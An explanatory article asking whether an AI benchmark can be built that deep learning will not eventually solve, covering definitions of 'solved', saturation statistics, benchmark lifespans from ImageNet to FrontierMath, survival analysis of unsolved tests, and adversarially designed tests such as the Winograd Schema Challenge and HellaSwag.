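# Can an AI benchmark be built that deep learning cannot eventually solve?

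## What is claimed, and when does a benchmark count as solved?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Deep learning is the method behind almost all of the leading systems of 2026. Engineers build a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, and train it by changing those numbers little by little until its outputs fit a body of data. Much of the method's reputation rests on benchmark scores. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on a million photographs from the ImageNet collection, and it identified objects far better than any other software of the time (*Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, MIT Technology Review, 2023). Since then, people have published tests in school mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming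 that the systems of the time did badly on, and newer systems soon did well on them.

Many people conclude from this that deep learning will eventually solve any benchmark that anyone builds. Others object that a high score may come from answers the system had memorised or looked up, and so may prove less than it seems to. The dispute is hard to judge because "solve" has at least four common meanings, and "any benchmark" leaves unclear which system has to do the solving.

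### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose that one task in a benchmark reads as follows. A shop sells pens in packs of 12, and a school needs 150 pens; how many packs must it buy? The answer is 13, since 12 packs hold only 144 pens. A single question or task of this kind is an *item*, and a thousand of them would make a respectable benchmark of school arithmetic. (GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a real benchmark of this sort.)

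The *verifier* is the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. For the pen item, a few lines of code can compare the system's answer with a key containing "13". The programmer must still decide how strict the comparison should be, because a strict one rejects "thirteen packs", which is correct. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguished between marking by an ordinary program, by a language model and by people in a 2026 episode of Epoch AI's podcast. If the item asked for a letter to the head teacher explaining the order, instead of a number, the few lines of code would be useless. A person could be paid to mark the letter, or a language model could mark it against a list of points for less money, if one trusts the language model.

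The *score* is usually the share of items that the verifier accepts, so 950 correct answers out of 1,000 give a score of 95%. In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, questioned an assumption behind this method, that the system starts afresh on each item and the evaluator averages the results. A person who worked through a thousand pen problems would get quicker and stop forgetting to round up. An average over separate items doesn't measure that kind of learning.

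A score means little without something to compare it with. The *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. For the pen item the group might be ten-year-olds or accountants, with or without a calculator, and the choice can move the number a long way. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one, has at least three candidates for a baseline:

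- At least two people solved every puzzle within two attempts, as ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the test, reported at its launch. That suggests a baseline of 100%.
- The average for ordinary people was 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.
- François Chollet, who created the ARC series, had estimated before the launch that a smart person would score over 95% with no training; the estimate appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

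These figures are all correct. A system that scored 70% would do better than a typical person but well short of a panel of people, and a journalist could report either comparison.

Every benchmark also needs rules on which tools a system may use, such as a calculator or web search, and on how many attempts and how much computing time it gets. The rules must also cover the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, because the same model can do better or worse in a different harness. "Deep learning system" is usually defined broadly, as a neural network trained on data together with whatever tools and harness it may use. A stricter definition counts only the network's own direct output. Under that definition, a model that solves the pen problem by writing and running a short program has not solved it by deep learning alone.

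OpenAI's entry in the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest shows how much depends on such rules. In a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI reported that the first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. The score is therefore 11 if only first answers count and 12 if nine submissions are allowed. The best human team solved 11. It is also not simple to say which system solved the problems. OpenAI used no harness built for the contest, but GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit.

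Researchers score repeated attempts in two standard ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If a system gets the pen item right nine times in ten, and its attempts are independent, its pass@10 is practically 100% and its pass^10 is about 35%.

Whoever wrote the pen item may have posted it on a website with the answer underneath, so a model may have seen both in training. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered its training data. An item written later cannot have been in those data, although an older, nearly identical item might have been. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data or in anything the model can read during the test. A *held-out test* is one whose items the builders kept from the system and its developers until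 they had scored the system. If a model gets 95% on published arithmetic items and 70% on held-out items of the same difficulty, contamination is the first thing to suspect.

### Four meanings of "solved"

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) observe in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that there is no agreed working definition of when a benchmark is no longer useful. Some invented numbers help distinguish the possible definitions.

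Suppose the arithmetic benchmark has 1,000 items and the answer key is wrong for 40 of them. For example, the key might give 12 for the pen item because its author forgot to round up. A group of adults without calculators averages 88%. A new system gives the true answer to any item 99 times in 100, and its attempts are independent.

A benchmark is most commonly called solved when a system scores above the human baseline. The new system gets about 950 of the 960 sound items right and gets no credit for the 40 faulty ones, so it scores 95%. The human baseline is 88%, so the benchmark is solved by this definition.

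With 40 wrong answers in the key, even a system that never erred would score 96%, so the new system can gain only one more point, not five. To score 99%, a system would have to give about thirty wrong answers that matched the key, and the most likely explanation would be that it had seen the key.

Akhtar and colleagues instead compare systems with one another. They define *saturation* as the point where the best systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. Since good estimates of the true ceiling are rare, they use the best score so far in its place. When the best systems score alike but far below the true ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which a better system may end. They give a good reason for leaving human performance out of the definition. Systems that score 89% and 94% on the arithmetic benchmark both outscore the adults,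 but they can still be told apart.

Now suppose the five best systems score between 94.2% and 95.0% on a test of 1,000 items. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about one percentage point, because each score depends partly on which items the author happened to include. By the usual 95% criterion, a gap must be about two points to count as evidence that one system is better, and the widest gap here is 0.8 points. The benchmark is saturated, and nobody can tell from it which of the five is best.

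The school secretary who wants a machine to order pens needs it to be right every time. The new system is expected to get 86.8% of items right on all of ten attempts (0.96 × 0.99¹⁰), but only 35.1% on all of a hundred (0.96 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance that it gets all 960 sound items right in a single run is 0.99⁹⁶⁰, or roughly one in 15,500.

| Meaning of "solved" | What it takes on the invented benchmark | The new system | Solved? |
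|---|---|---|---|
| Above the human baseline | More than 88% | 95.0% | Yes |
| Near the ceiling that faulty items allow | Close to 96% | 95.0% | Yes |
| No longer separating the best systems | Top five within about 2 points, near the ceiling | 0.8 points apart | Yes |
| Right on every attempt | 96% of items right on all of 100 attempts | 35.1% | No |

The last row has a real counterpart. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) notes that in May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro, then one of the *frontier models* (the most capable models at a given date), still regularly missed one question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. Epoch's newsletter describes the item as something of a trick question, which people get wrong too, and adds that the model would probably be better at catching such a slip in a longer piece of work. It is sensible to demand perfection of a system that will run unsupervised,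 but unfair to demand it when testing whether deep learning has caught up with people, because people asked a hundred times would not be perfect either.

Saturation is the easiest of the four to establish from published scores, so it is usually the one at issue when somebody calls a benchmark finished. It also needs the most careful interpretation. Akhtar and colleagues allow that a saturated benchmark may show a task to be "solved", but only if the benchmark had *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its builders claim it measures. For example, a thousand pen problems may measure skill at pen problems very well but mathematical reasoning rather badly.

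### Four versions of the claim

With those meanings in hand, the claim about deep learning itself needs sorting out. It comes in at least four versions:

- (a) No benchmark built so far is unsolved.
- (b) For each fixed benchmark, some later system solves it.
- (c) For each system, someone can build a benchmark that it fails.
- (d) One system passes every test that people can devise.

Version (a) is about the present, and it is false under any of the four meanings. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used text benchmarks, so more than half were not saturated. In May 2026, Epoch AI described several kinds of reasoning test as far from saturated. For one test, its staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled the parts, and asked AI systems which step of the manual each part first appears in. The best models scored around 40%. The staff had no proper human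 baseline, but limited trials suggested that people could finish the whole task in well under half an hour.

The second version is far harder to refute because it has no deadline. If a benchmark has stood for ten years, a believer can always say that deep learning will solve it later. Evidence could count against the claim only if it included a date, and its better-known defenders do give at least a rough one.

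Claim (b) does not imply (d). Every benchmark could eventually be solved, each by a different system, without any single system solving them all. In the same way, every lock in a building can have a key that opens it without the building having a master key.

Version (c), that every system fails some benchmark, is the negation of (d), that one system passes them all, provided both cover the same set of benchmarks. So (c) and (d) cannot both be true, but (b) and (c) can. Suppose benchmark 1 consists of one-step arithmetic problems, benchmark 2 of two-step problems, and so on without end. Suppose also that the best system of year 1 can handle one step, the best system of year 2 can handle up to two, and so on. Then every benchmark is eventually solved, since the 50-step benchmark is solved in year 50. Every system also fails some benchmark, since the best system of year 50 fails on 51 steps.

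MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that Adamczewski developed, comes fairly close to this in practice. The AI system gets an existing program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves identically. Adamczewski chose the task because its difficulty can be adjusted, from ten-line utilities to software with tens of millions of lines. On Epoch AI's podcast, he said that many of the early tasks were already saturated, but that the hardest, at around a hundred thousand lines, were still unsolved. His best guess was that a larger budget would be enough to solve those too. Unlike the arithmetical ladder, this one has a top, because there is a largest program that anyone has ever written. A system that could re-create that program would satisfy something like (d) for re-creating existing software, though it might still be poor at other tasks,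 such as assembling furniture.

### Who holds which version

The slogan comes from Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that his one firm belief in the company's early days was that "one doesn't bet against deep learning." He added that whenever an obstacle appears, researchers find a way around it within six months or a year. This is (b) with a time limit. It is also as much a claim about researchers as about networks, since the way around an obstacle may be a new training method and not just a bigger model.

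In the same interview Sutskever partly endorsed (d). He reasoned that if a human brain can do something, a big artificial neural network could do something similar, and he described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point where AI can do any task that a person can. He did not claim that anyone had reached it. Two years later, in a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he still dismissed a doubt about one training technique by saying that there is "nothing deep learning can't do". He also said there that present models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he was puzzled that they did so well on hard evaluations yet, when asked to fix a program, could replace one bug with another and then bring the first one back. The two remarks are consistent because the first is about what deep learning can eventually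 achieve and the second is about the systems of 2025.

Yao states (b) most plainly, in his essay *The Second Half*. He writes that the field already has a recipe that solves new and harder benchmarks "pretty soon (and increasingly soon)": train a large network on a great deal of language, then let it reason and act, and reward it for success. He expects this only of tests built on the usual assumptions, that a system works alone, is marked automatically and meets every task independently of the others. He urges researchers to build tests that drop those assumptions, so that the recipe fails and somebody has to invent something new. That advice makes sense only if (c) is true of the present recipe, at least for tests of an unfamiliar kind.

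Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, usually argues from (c). He points to something current systems get wrong as evidence that they lack a mechanism people have. The standard reply is that the next system will get it right, which is (b). Each side tends to treat the other's claim as contradicting its own, but neither claim refutes the other. Marcus has also made a prediction that can conflict with (b) when (b) includes a deadline. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed tasks that he did not expect AI to manage by the end of 2029. If systems do all of them before then, he was wrong about the date, and if they do not, anyone who had promised them within a year was wrong.

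A benchmark builder needs only a modest form of (c). Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, gave a practical version on the organization's podcast. He said that if you want an AI system to do some task today, and it still fails after half a day of your best efforts, you can build a benchmark from that task. This rule does not predict how long the benchmark will last. That does not much bother Burnham, because he thinks even a benchmark that is saturated on the day of its release has taught its builders something.

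Chollet holds a more demanding form, because he restricts the kind of test. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, he expected o3 to have serious trouble with the next one, and he concluded in ARC Prize's announcement that people could still make unsaturated tests without drawing on expert knowledge. He would give up this claim once nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI, which is when he says AGI will have arrived. This condition is (d) restricted to tasks that ordinary people find easy. Sutskever's threshold is wider, since it covers anything that any person can do. Taken literally, (d) is wider still, because a system could meet both conditions without solving any of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems, which are mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer.

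## How long have benchmarks lasted before they were solved?

People who expect deep learning to solve any fixed benchmark mostly argue from past results. They list famous tests that have been solved, note how long each one lasted, and expect the next one to be solved too. But how long a test lasted depends on what counts as solving it, and how well the list predicts the next result depends partly on how the tests on it were chosen.

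### Eight well-known benchmarks

The eight benchmarks below were built to measure current systems, not to show that deep learning lacks something. In ImageNet's yearly contest, programs had to name the main object in a photograph, and an answer counted as right if the correct name was among the program's five guesses. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of short language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, has research-level mathematics problems.

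| Benchmark | Released | Best score around release | Near the ceiling | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | September 2010 | 72% | 95%, February 2015 | 53 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 88, June 2019 | 14 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 72 | 90, January 2021 | 20 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 90%, December 2023 | 39 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | 95%, September 2024 | 42 |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 55% | 92%, March 2023 | 17 |
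| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | above 90%, late 2025 | about 24 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 98%, September 2026 | 14 |

For the first four benchmarks, the scores are commonly quoted figures, rounded, and the end date is when a system first passed the published estimate of human performance. For the other four, the end date is when the best score was above 90%. The release scores for MATH and GPQA come from Akhtar and colleagues. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham said GPQA became saturated in the winter of 2025. The later scores for GSM8K and MATH come from Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Skuse also says GSM8K lasted just over two years, but OpenAI published it in October 2021 and GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, 17 months later.

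The eight benchmarks lasted a median of 22 months before they were solved. They show no trend toward being solved faster, although people often say that benchmarks are. GLUE, from 2018, lasted as long as FrontierMath Tier 4, from 2025, and two benchmarks from the years between lasted almost three times as long. The items did get harder. An ordinary reader can do a typical GLUE item in seconds, while a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks.

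A benchmark's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to how long it will last. Skuse describes Google DeepMind's 2019 Mathematics Dataset, whose questions a bright schoolchild could answer. Models did not pass 90% on it until 2023, so it lasted nearly three years longer than Tier 4.

How long a benchmark lasted can depend more on which score counts as solving it than on anything else. An average PhD student in computer science scored around 40% on MATH, according to Skuse. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% in June 2022, so by that human baseline MATH lasted 15 months rather than 42. Google's T5 came within a point of the human baseline on SuperGLUE in October 2019, five months after the benchmark's release, but no system passed that baseline for another 15 months.

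### The fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 has the best-documented history of the eight. Epoch AI published it in July 2025 with 50 problems and kept 48 private for scoring. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. xAI's Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems that month, or 2%, though network errors spoiled its attempts at eight of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

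In the autumn GPT-5 Pro reached 13%, one problem more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes that lead as not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro set the next record by solving 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

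In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and withdrew 7, which left 43 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The software company Digital Applied (2026) reported that the same model, GPT-5.5, scored roughly 35% before the changes and about 72.5% after them. In September OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. That corresponds to 40 of 41 problems, because the other two are public and do not count towards the score. QbitAI reported that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

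The record score rose by 60 points between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, but the repair of the test may account for more than half of that. The repair doesn't change the 14 months, since Astra reached the ceiling when it did, but it does mean that the earlier scores were too low and the final climb was less sudden than it looked.

Epoch also changed other test conditions. From November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and its staff ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the companies' websites. A curve fitted to these scores therefore combines results from several slightly different tests.

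### A study of sixty benchmarks

Eight famous cases can't show how common saturation is, because benchmarks become famous partly by being solved in public. Akhtar and colleagues chose their sample more systematically. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and found two more candidates by searching highly cited papers. They then left out benchmarks with images, unclear marking rules or no up-to-date leaderboard, and added some to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old.

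They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, including 14 as very highly saturated. The rating comes from an index, which they calculate from the best and the fifth-best score on a benchmark's leaderboard:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which is roughly how far apart two equally good systems would typically score by chance. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows larger than chance can explain, S falls towards 0. The researchers call a benchmark highly saturated when S is at least 0.7 and very highly saturated when S is at least 0.9.

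The standard error depends on the number of items, m:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m ]

One would expect m to be the number of items in the test. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root instead. Their benchmarks run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the few huge ones to dominate the results. This choice has a large effect. Take a benchmark with 400 items, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90%:

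| | Reduced sample (m = √400 = 20) | Full sample (m = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 9.0 points | 2.0 points |
| R | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| S | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Rating | Very high | Moderate |

The same scores from five systems on the same items can make the benchmark either almost completely saturated or only moderately saturated. With the full sample, a 400-item benchmark would need an S above 0.98 on the researchers' own version to keep a "high" rating.

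When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, the order of the 60 benchmarks barely changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 (18.3%) kept the same rating. Using the full number can only lower S, so fewer than 29 benchmarks would count as highly saturated. For MATH-500, a 500-item selection from MATH, S drops from 0.92 to 0.14, though the five best models score between 98.2% and 99.2%.

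So the ordering of benchmarks is fairly trustworthy, but the count of 29 is not. This doesn't mean the true number is tiny, because the cut-off of 0.7 is strict. S exceeds it only when the gap between the best and fifth models is less than 0.6 standard errors, whereas the usual 95% criterion treats two scores as alike up to a gap of about two. On MATH-500, the gap is 1.4 standard errors with all 500 items, so the usual test can't separate the two models, even though S is only 0.14. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that the researchers rate as highly saturated at 0.77, the gap is 2.9 standard errors with all 1,000 items, so the usual test does separate them. The usual test's results therefore match the researchers' rating of MATH-500 but not their rating of LiveCodeBench.

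A high S also doesn't mean anyone has solved the benchmark, because the formula doesn't include the maximum possible score. LiveBench, whose builders replace its questions regularly, has an S of 0.99, but its best scores are around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues count this as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks had stopped separating the leading models, but on an unknown number of them the best scores were still well below the maximum.

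When the researchers fitted a regression with many properties at once, a benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Answer format, using templates to write the items, and keeping the test private made no reliable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

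Part of the effect of test size comes from how the index is calculated. Having fewer items increases the standard error, which lowers R and raises S, regardless of the models' abilities. Doubling the number of items will therefore lower S even if the items are no harder.

The simple comparison by age is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. The researchers say this trend is not statistically significant. If the 60 benchmarks were split into three age groups of 20, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 percentage points, so a 12-point gap could easily be due to chance.

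The weak trend may be evidence against claim (b), since a believer in that claim would expect most old benchmarks to be saturated, and nearly half were not. But it may also reflect missing results. The researchers note that many leaderboards lack the newest models, so an old benchmark can look unsaturated only because nobody has run a 2026 model on it.

### Counting 80% as solved

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) used a much simpler rule. They collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks, and counted a benchmark as solved if any model had scored at least 80%. By this rule, 27 of the 52 were solved.

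The proportions, 52% here and 48% for Akhtar and colleagues, measure different things. LiveBench, at 79%, would just miss the 80% line and count as unsolved here, but Akhtar and colleagues give it one of the highest possible ratings for saturation. By contrast, GPQA would count as solved because its five best models in their data scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, yet later models still improved on it.

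Models had solved at most 73% of the pre-2025 benchmarks in Deveci and Ataman's counts, which is a high share but less than the "nearly all" they claim. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 came from 2025, 8 from 2024 and 2 from earlier years, so 10 were older than 2025. Even if all 27 solved benchmarks were also older than 2025, the solved share would be 27 out of 37.

They also noticed that companies tend to leave a benchmark out of later reports once their models do well on it. This affects any study that draws its sample from company reports, including the one by Akhtar and colleagues. The omitted benchmarks are mostly old and solved, so leaving them out of the sample makes the link between age and saturation look weaker than it is.

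### Which benchmarks get onto the list

Even if every benchmark so far had been solved within five years, we could infer the same about the next one only if it resembled the earlier ones. It might not, because people don't choose benchmarks at random.

Benchmark builders choose tasks a little beyond current systems, because a test cannot rank systems that all score zero. On six of the eight benchmarks in the first table, the best system already scored above a third around the time of release. Burnham advises builders to try a few of the harder items on current models before they spend months on the rest, and to turn to another project if the models succeed. That advice is sensible, but it leads to benchmarks that a modest advance is enough to solve. The fact that such a benchmark was solved quickly is weak evidence about tasks far beyond current systems.

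They also choose tasks that are easy to mark. Adamczewski said on Epoch's podcast that a program can check the answers in basically all traditional benchmarks. Skuse says mathematics is a popular testing ground because a computer can verify an answer without an expensive experiment or a subjective judgment. The bottleneck for FrontierMath: Open Problems was finding interesting problems whose solutions a program could check.

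A verifier that marks a test can also reward a model in training, thousands of times a day, for getting similar tasks right. We would therefore expect deep learning to improve fastest on tasks that make convenient benchmarks. If so, the record of past benchmarks would make progress look faster than it will be on tasks that are hard to mark. At least one benchmark is evidence against this. People mark the self-contained office tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, yet Burnham described it as close to saturated.

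Most benchmarks never become well known enough to leave a record of how long they lasted. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, drawn from the largest public collection of scores. Only 51% of them had results from three or more dates. Only 654, or 17%, had at least five results spread over a year or more, the minimum for studying how scores progressed. The most popular 10% of the language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined.

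Researchers probably gave up on some of the forgotten benchmarks because they were hard. Others were dull, badly made or overshadowed by a similar test from a more famous laboratory, and a model from 2026 might solve them at the first attempt. Ott and colleagues point out that scores can level off because the technology is stuck, because researchers have lost interest or because the test has no room left for improvement, and one can't tell which from the curve alone. Popular benchmarks also attract more teams, so they should be solved sooner than neglected ones of equal difficulty.

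Flat scores do not necessarily mean that progress has reached a limit. In the same study, Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score histories by shape (some benchmarks had several, for different measures). Scores grew steadily in 460 of them, and rose early and then levelled off in 378. In the remaining 241, or 22%, scores stayed almost flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

### Benchmarks that are still running

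Recent benchmarks raise a different difficulty. One that came out two months ago and remains unsolved has not shown that it will last, but leaving it out of the record would be a mistake too. Medical statisticians face this problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that such a patient survived for at least, say, 30 months, and they call the observation *censored*. Five invented benchmarks show what difference this makes:

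| Benchmark | Months since release | State |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Solved at month 12 |
| B | 15 | Unsolved so far |
| C | 18 | Solved at month 18 |
| D | 30 | Unsolved so far |
| E | 40 | Solved at month 40 |

Someone who looks only at the solved ones gets a median life of 18 months. The standard method for censored data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, goes through the months in order and asks at each solution what share of the benchmarks still under observation survived it:

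- At month 12 all five are under observation and one falls, so the estimated share surviving is 4/5, or 0.80.
- B drops out at month 15. It was unsolved when last seen, so the estimate stays where it is.
- At month 18 three are left (C, D and E) and one falls. The share is now 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53.
- D drops out at month 30, again without changing the estimate.
- At month 40 only E is left, and it falls, which takes the share to zero.

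The share of benchmarks still unsolved first drops below one half at month 40, so the estimated median life is 40 months, more than twice the figure from the solved benchmarks alone. The estimate is very unstable because there are so few cases. If somebody solves D next month, it would fall to 31 months.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The best of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. The benchmark was only about two months old in October 2026, and each of the eight benchmarks in the first table took at least 14 months to reach its end date, so a score of 3% at this age is not evidence for or against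 deep learning eventually solving it.

Deveci and Ataman's 15 unsolved benchmarks from 2025 are in much the same position. Deveci and Ataman collected the scores that August, when the benchmarks were at most eight months old. They took the fact that the unsolved benchmarks were so new as a sign that older ones had been solved quickly. That is partly right, but new benchmarks would make up much of the unsolved group even if benchmarks typically lasted several years.

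Censoring can also make benchmark lives seem to be getting shorter when they are not. FrontierMath Tier 4 is in the first table because models solved it quickly. A benchmark from July 2025 that lasts five years will not have a completed life to list until 2030. For recently released benchmarks, any list of completed lives will therefore contain only short ones, whether or not progress has sped up.

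The survival calculation also assumes that benchmarks are solved independently of one another, but they tend to be solved in groups. Burnham recalls three such waves. Models of about GPT-4's level mastered the easier question-answering tests, the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) mastered several mathematical ones, and coding agents have recently mastered tasks that benchmark builders had thought were hard. GPQA was an exception and stayed useful for about a year after the first reasoning models arrived. If most of the benchmarks in the first table were solved in a few such waves, the table contains far fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. How long a new benchmark lasts would then depend mainly on when the next wave comes, and the average life of past benchmarks is little help in predicting that.

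## What happened to tests designed to defeat deep learning?

Unlike the builders of those eight well-known benchmarks, some researchers have designed tests that they expected deep learning to fail, and explained why. Those tests bear more directly on whether a benchmark can stay unsolved. If a system does well on one, the builder's reason was wrong, or at least did not apply to later systems.

### Questions that need common sense

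In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known one begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and ends with either "large" or "small". "It" refers to the trophy if the last word is "large" and to the suitcase if it is "small". Readers hardly notice making the choice, because they know how objects and containers work.

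Levesque used pairs to rule out shortcuts. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will answer "the suitcase" for both sentences, so it is right when the word is "small" and wrong when it is "large". Over many pairs it averages 50%, as does any other rule that ignores the changed word. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could answer from word associations, such as one in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast. He and his colleagues thought that only a program with a lot of everyday knowledge could do well on the remaining schemas.

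*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the test was built and defeated. Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour, and the standard collection has 285 sentences. People get around 95% right. At the only competition, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. The first system to beat chance on the Winograd sentences themselves scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

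Deep learning then beat the challenge within a year. A system built by Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, reached 72.5% in May 2019, and Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% that November. Both teams took a large language model, already trained on an enormous body of text, and trained it further on pronoun problems. In 2011 another researcher, Ed Hovy, had told one of the test's builders that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources.

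Sakaguchi's team had set out to build a harder replacement. Their WinoGrande has about 44,000 pronoun problems, written by paid online workers, and the team removed those that a simple classifier could answer. People scored 94% on it, and the best model at release scored 79%. But the problems were also excellent training material, and the model that scored 90.1% on the original challenge was trained on them. WinoGrande itself lasted longer. UNICORN, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, reached 87% in 2021, and GPT-4 scored about the same two years later. Some of the remaining gap between models and people may be due to the questions, many of which Kocijan and colleagues consider flawed.

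Davis and several of the challenge's other builders accept that machines have beaten it, but not that the machines have common sense. As some evidence that the test was easier than it looked, they cite other researchers' finding that 37 of the 273 sentences most often used for scoring (13.6%) could be solved by word association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. Word association is enough to pick the roof because people often repair roofs and seldom repair trees.

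That flaw alone does not explain the 90.1% score. A system that got all 37 of those sentences right and guessed at the other 236 would score about 57%, which was also the 2018 result. To reach 90.1%, it would also have to get about 89% of the other 236 right. Kocijan and colleagues cite a study by Yanai Elazar and others in which existing models did much worse after the researchers tightened the scoring and changed the training. They add that the study did not cover newer models without special training on such problems.

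Their main conclusion is that they were wrong to assume a machine must use common sense to work out what "it" means because people do. They now doubt that any large set of small, similar questions can test common sense. They suggest asking for free-form answers about long documents instead, although these are much harder to mark.

### Questions that current models get wrong

A benchmark builder can run existing models on many questions and keep the ones they get wrong, rather than argue about what deep learning lacks. Rowan Zellers and colleagues did this in 2018 with SWAG, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a scene, usually from a video caption, and offers four possible next events. The true one comes from the caption, and a language model wrote the three false ones. The researchers then used *adversarial filtering* to make the false endings harder to detect.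 They trained a classifier to spot false endings, replaced the ones it spotted with others that fooled it, and repeated the process.

When SWAG came out in August 2018, the best model scored just under 60%, compared with 88% for a panel of people. In October, Google's BERT scored 86%. Zellers's team later trained BERT on the endings without the scenes, and it still scored about 75%, compared with 25% for guessing. It had evidently learned to recognise machine-written endings.

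The team repeated the procedure in 2019 with BERT as the filter and called the result HellaSwag. BERT's score fell to 47%, while people scored 96%. UNICORN reached 94% less than two years later.

Yixin Nie and colleagues replaced the automatic filter with people. For Adversarial NLI, released in 2019, paid writers read a short passage and wrote a statement about it, which a model had to label true, false or undecided. The writers tried to make the model choose the wrong label, and other people checked that it had. The researchers ran three rounds, each against stronger models. The best model at release scored about 44% on the last round, where guessing gives 33%, and Google's PaLM 2 scored about 67% on it in 2023. Developers of newer models seldom report results on the test, so it is one of the old benchmarks that were hard to count because results were missing.

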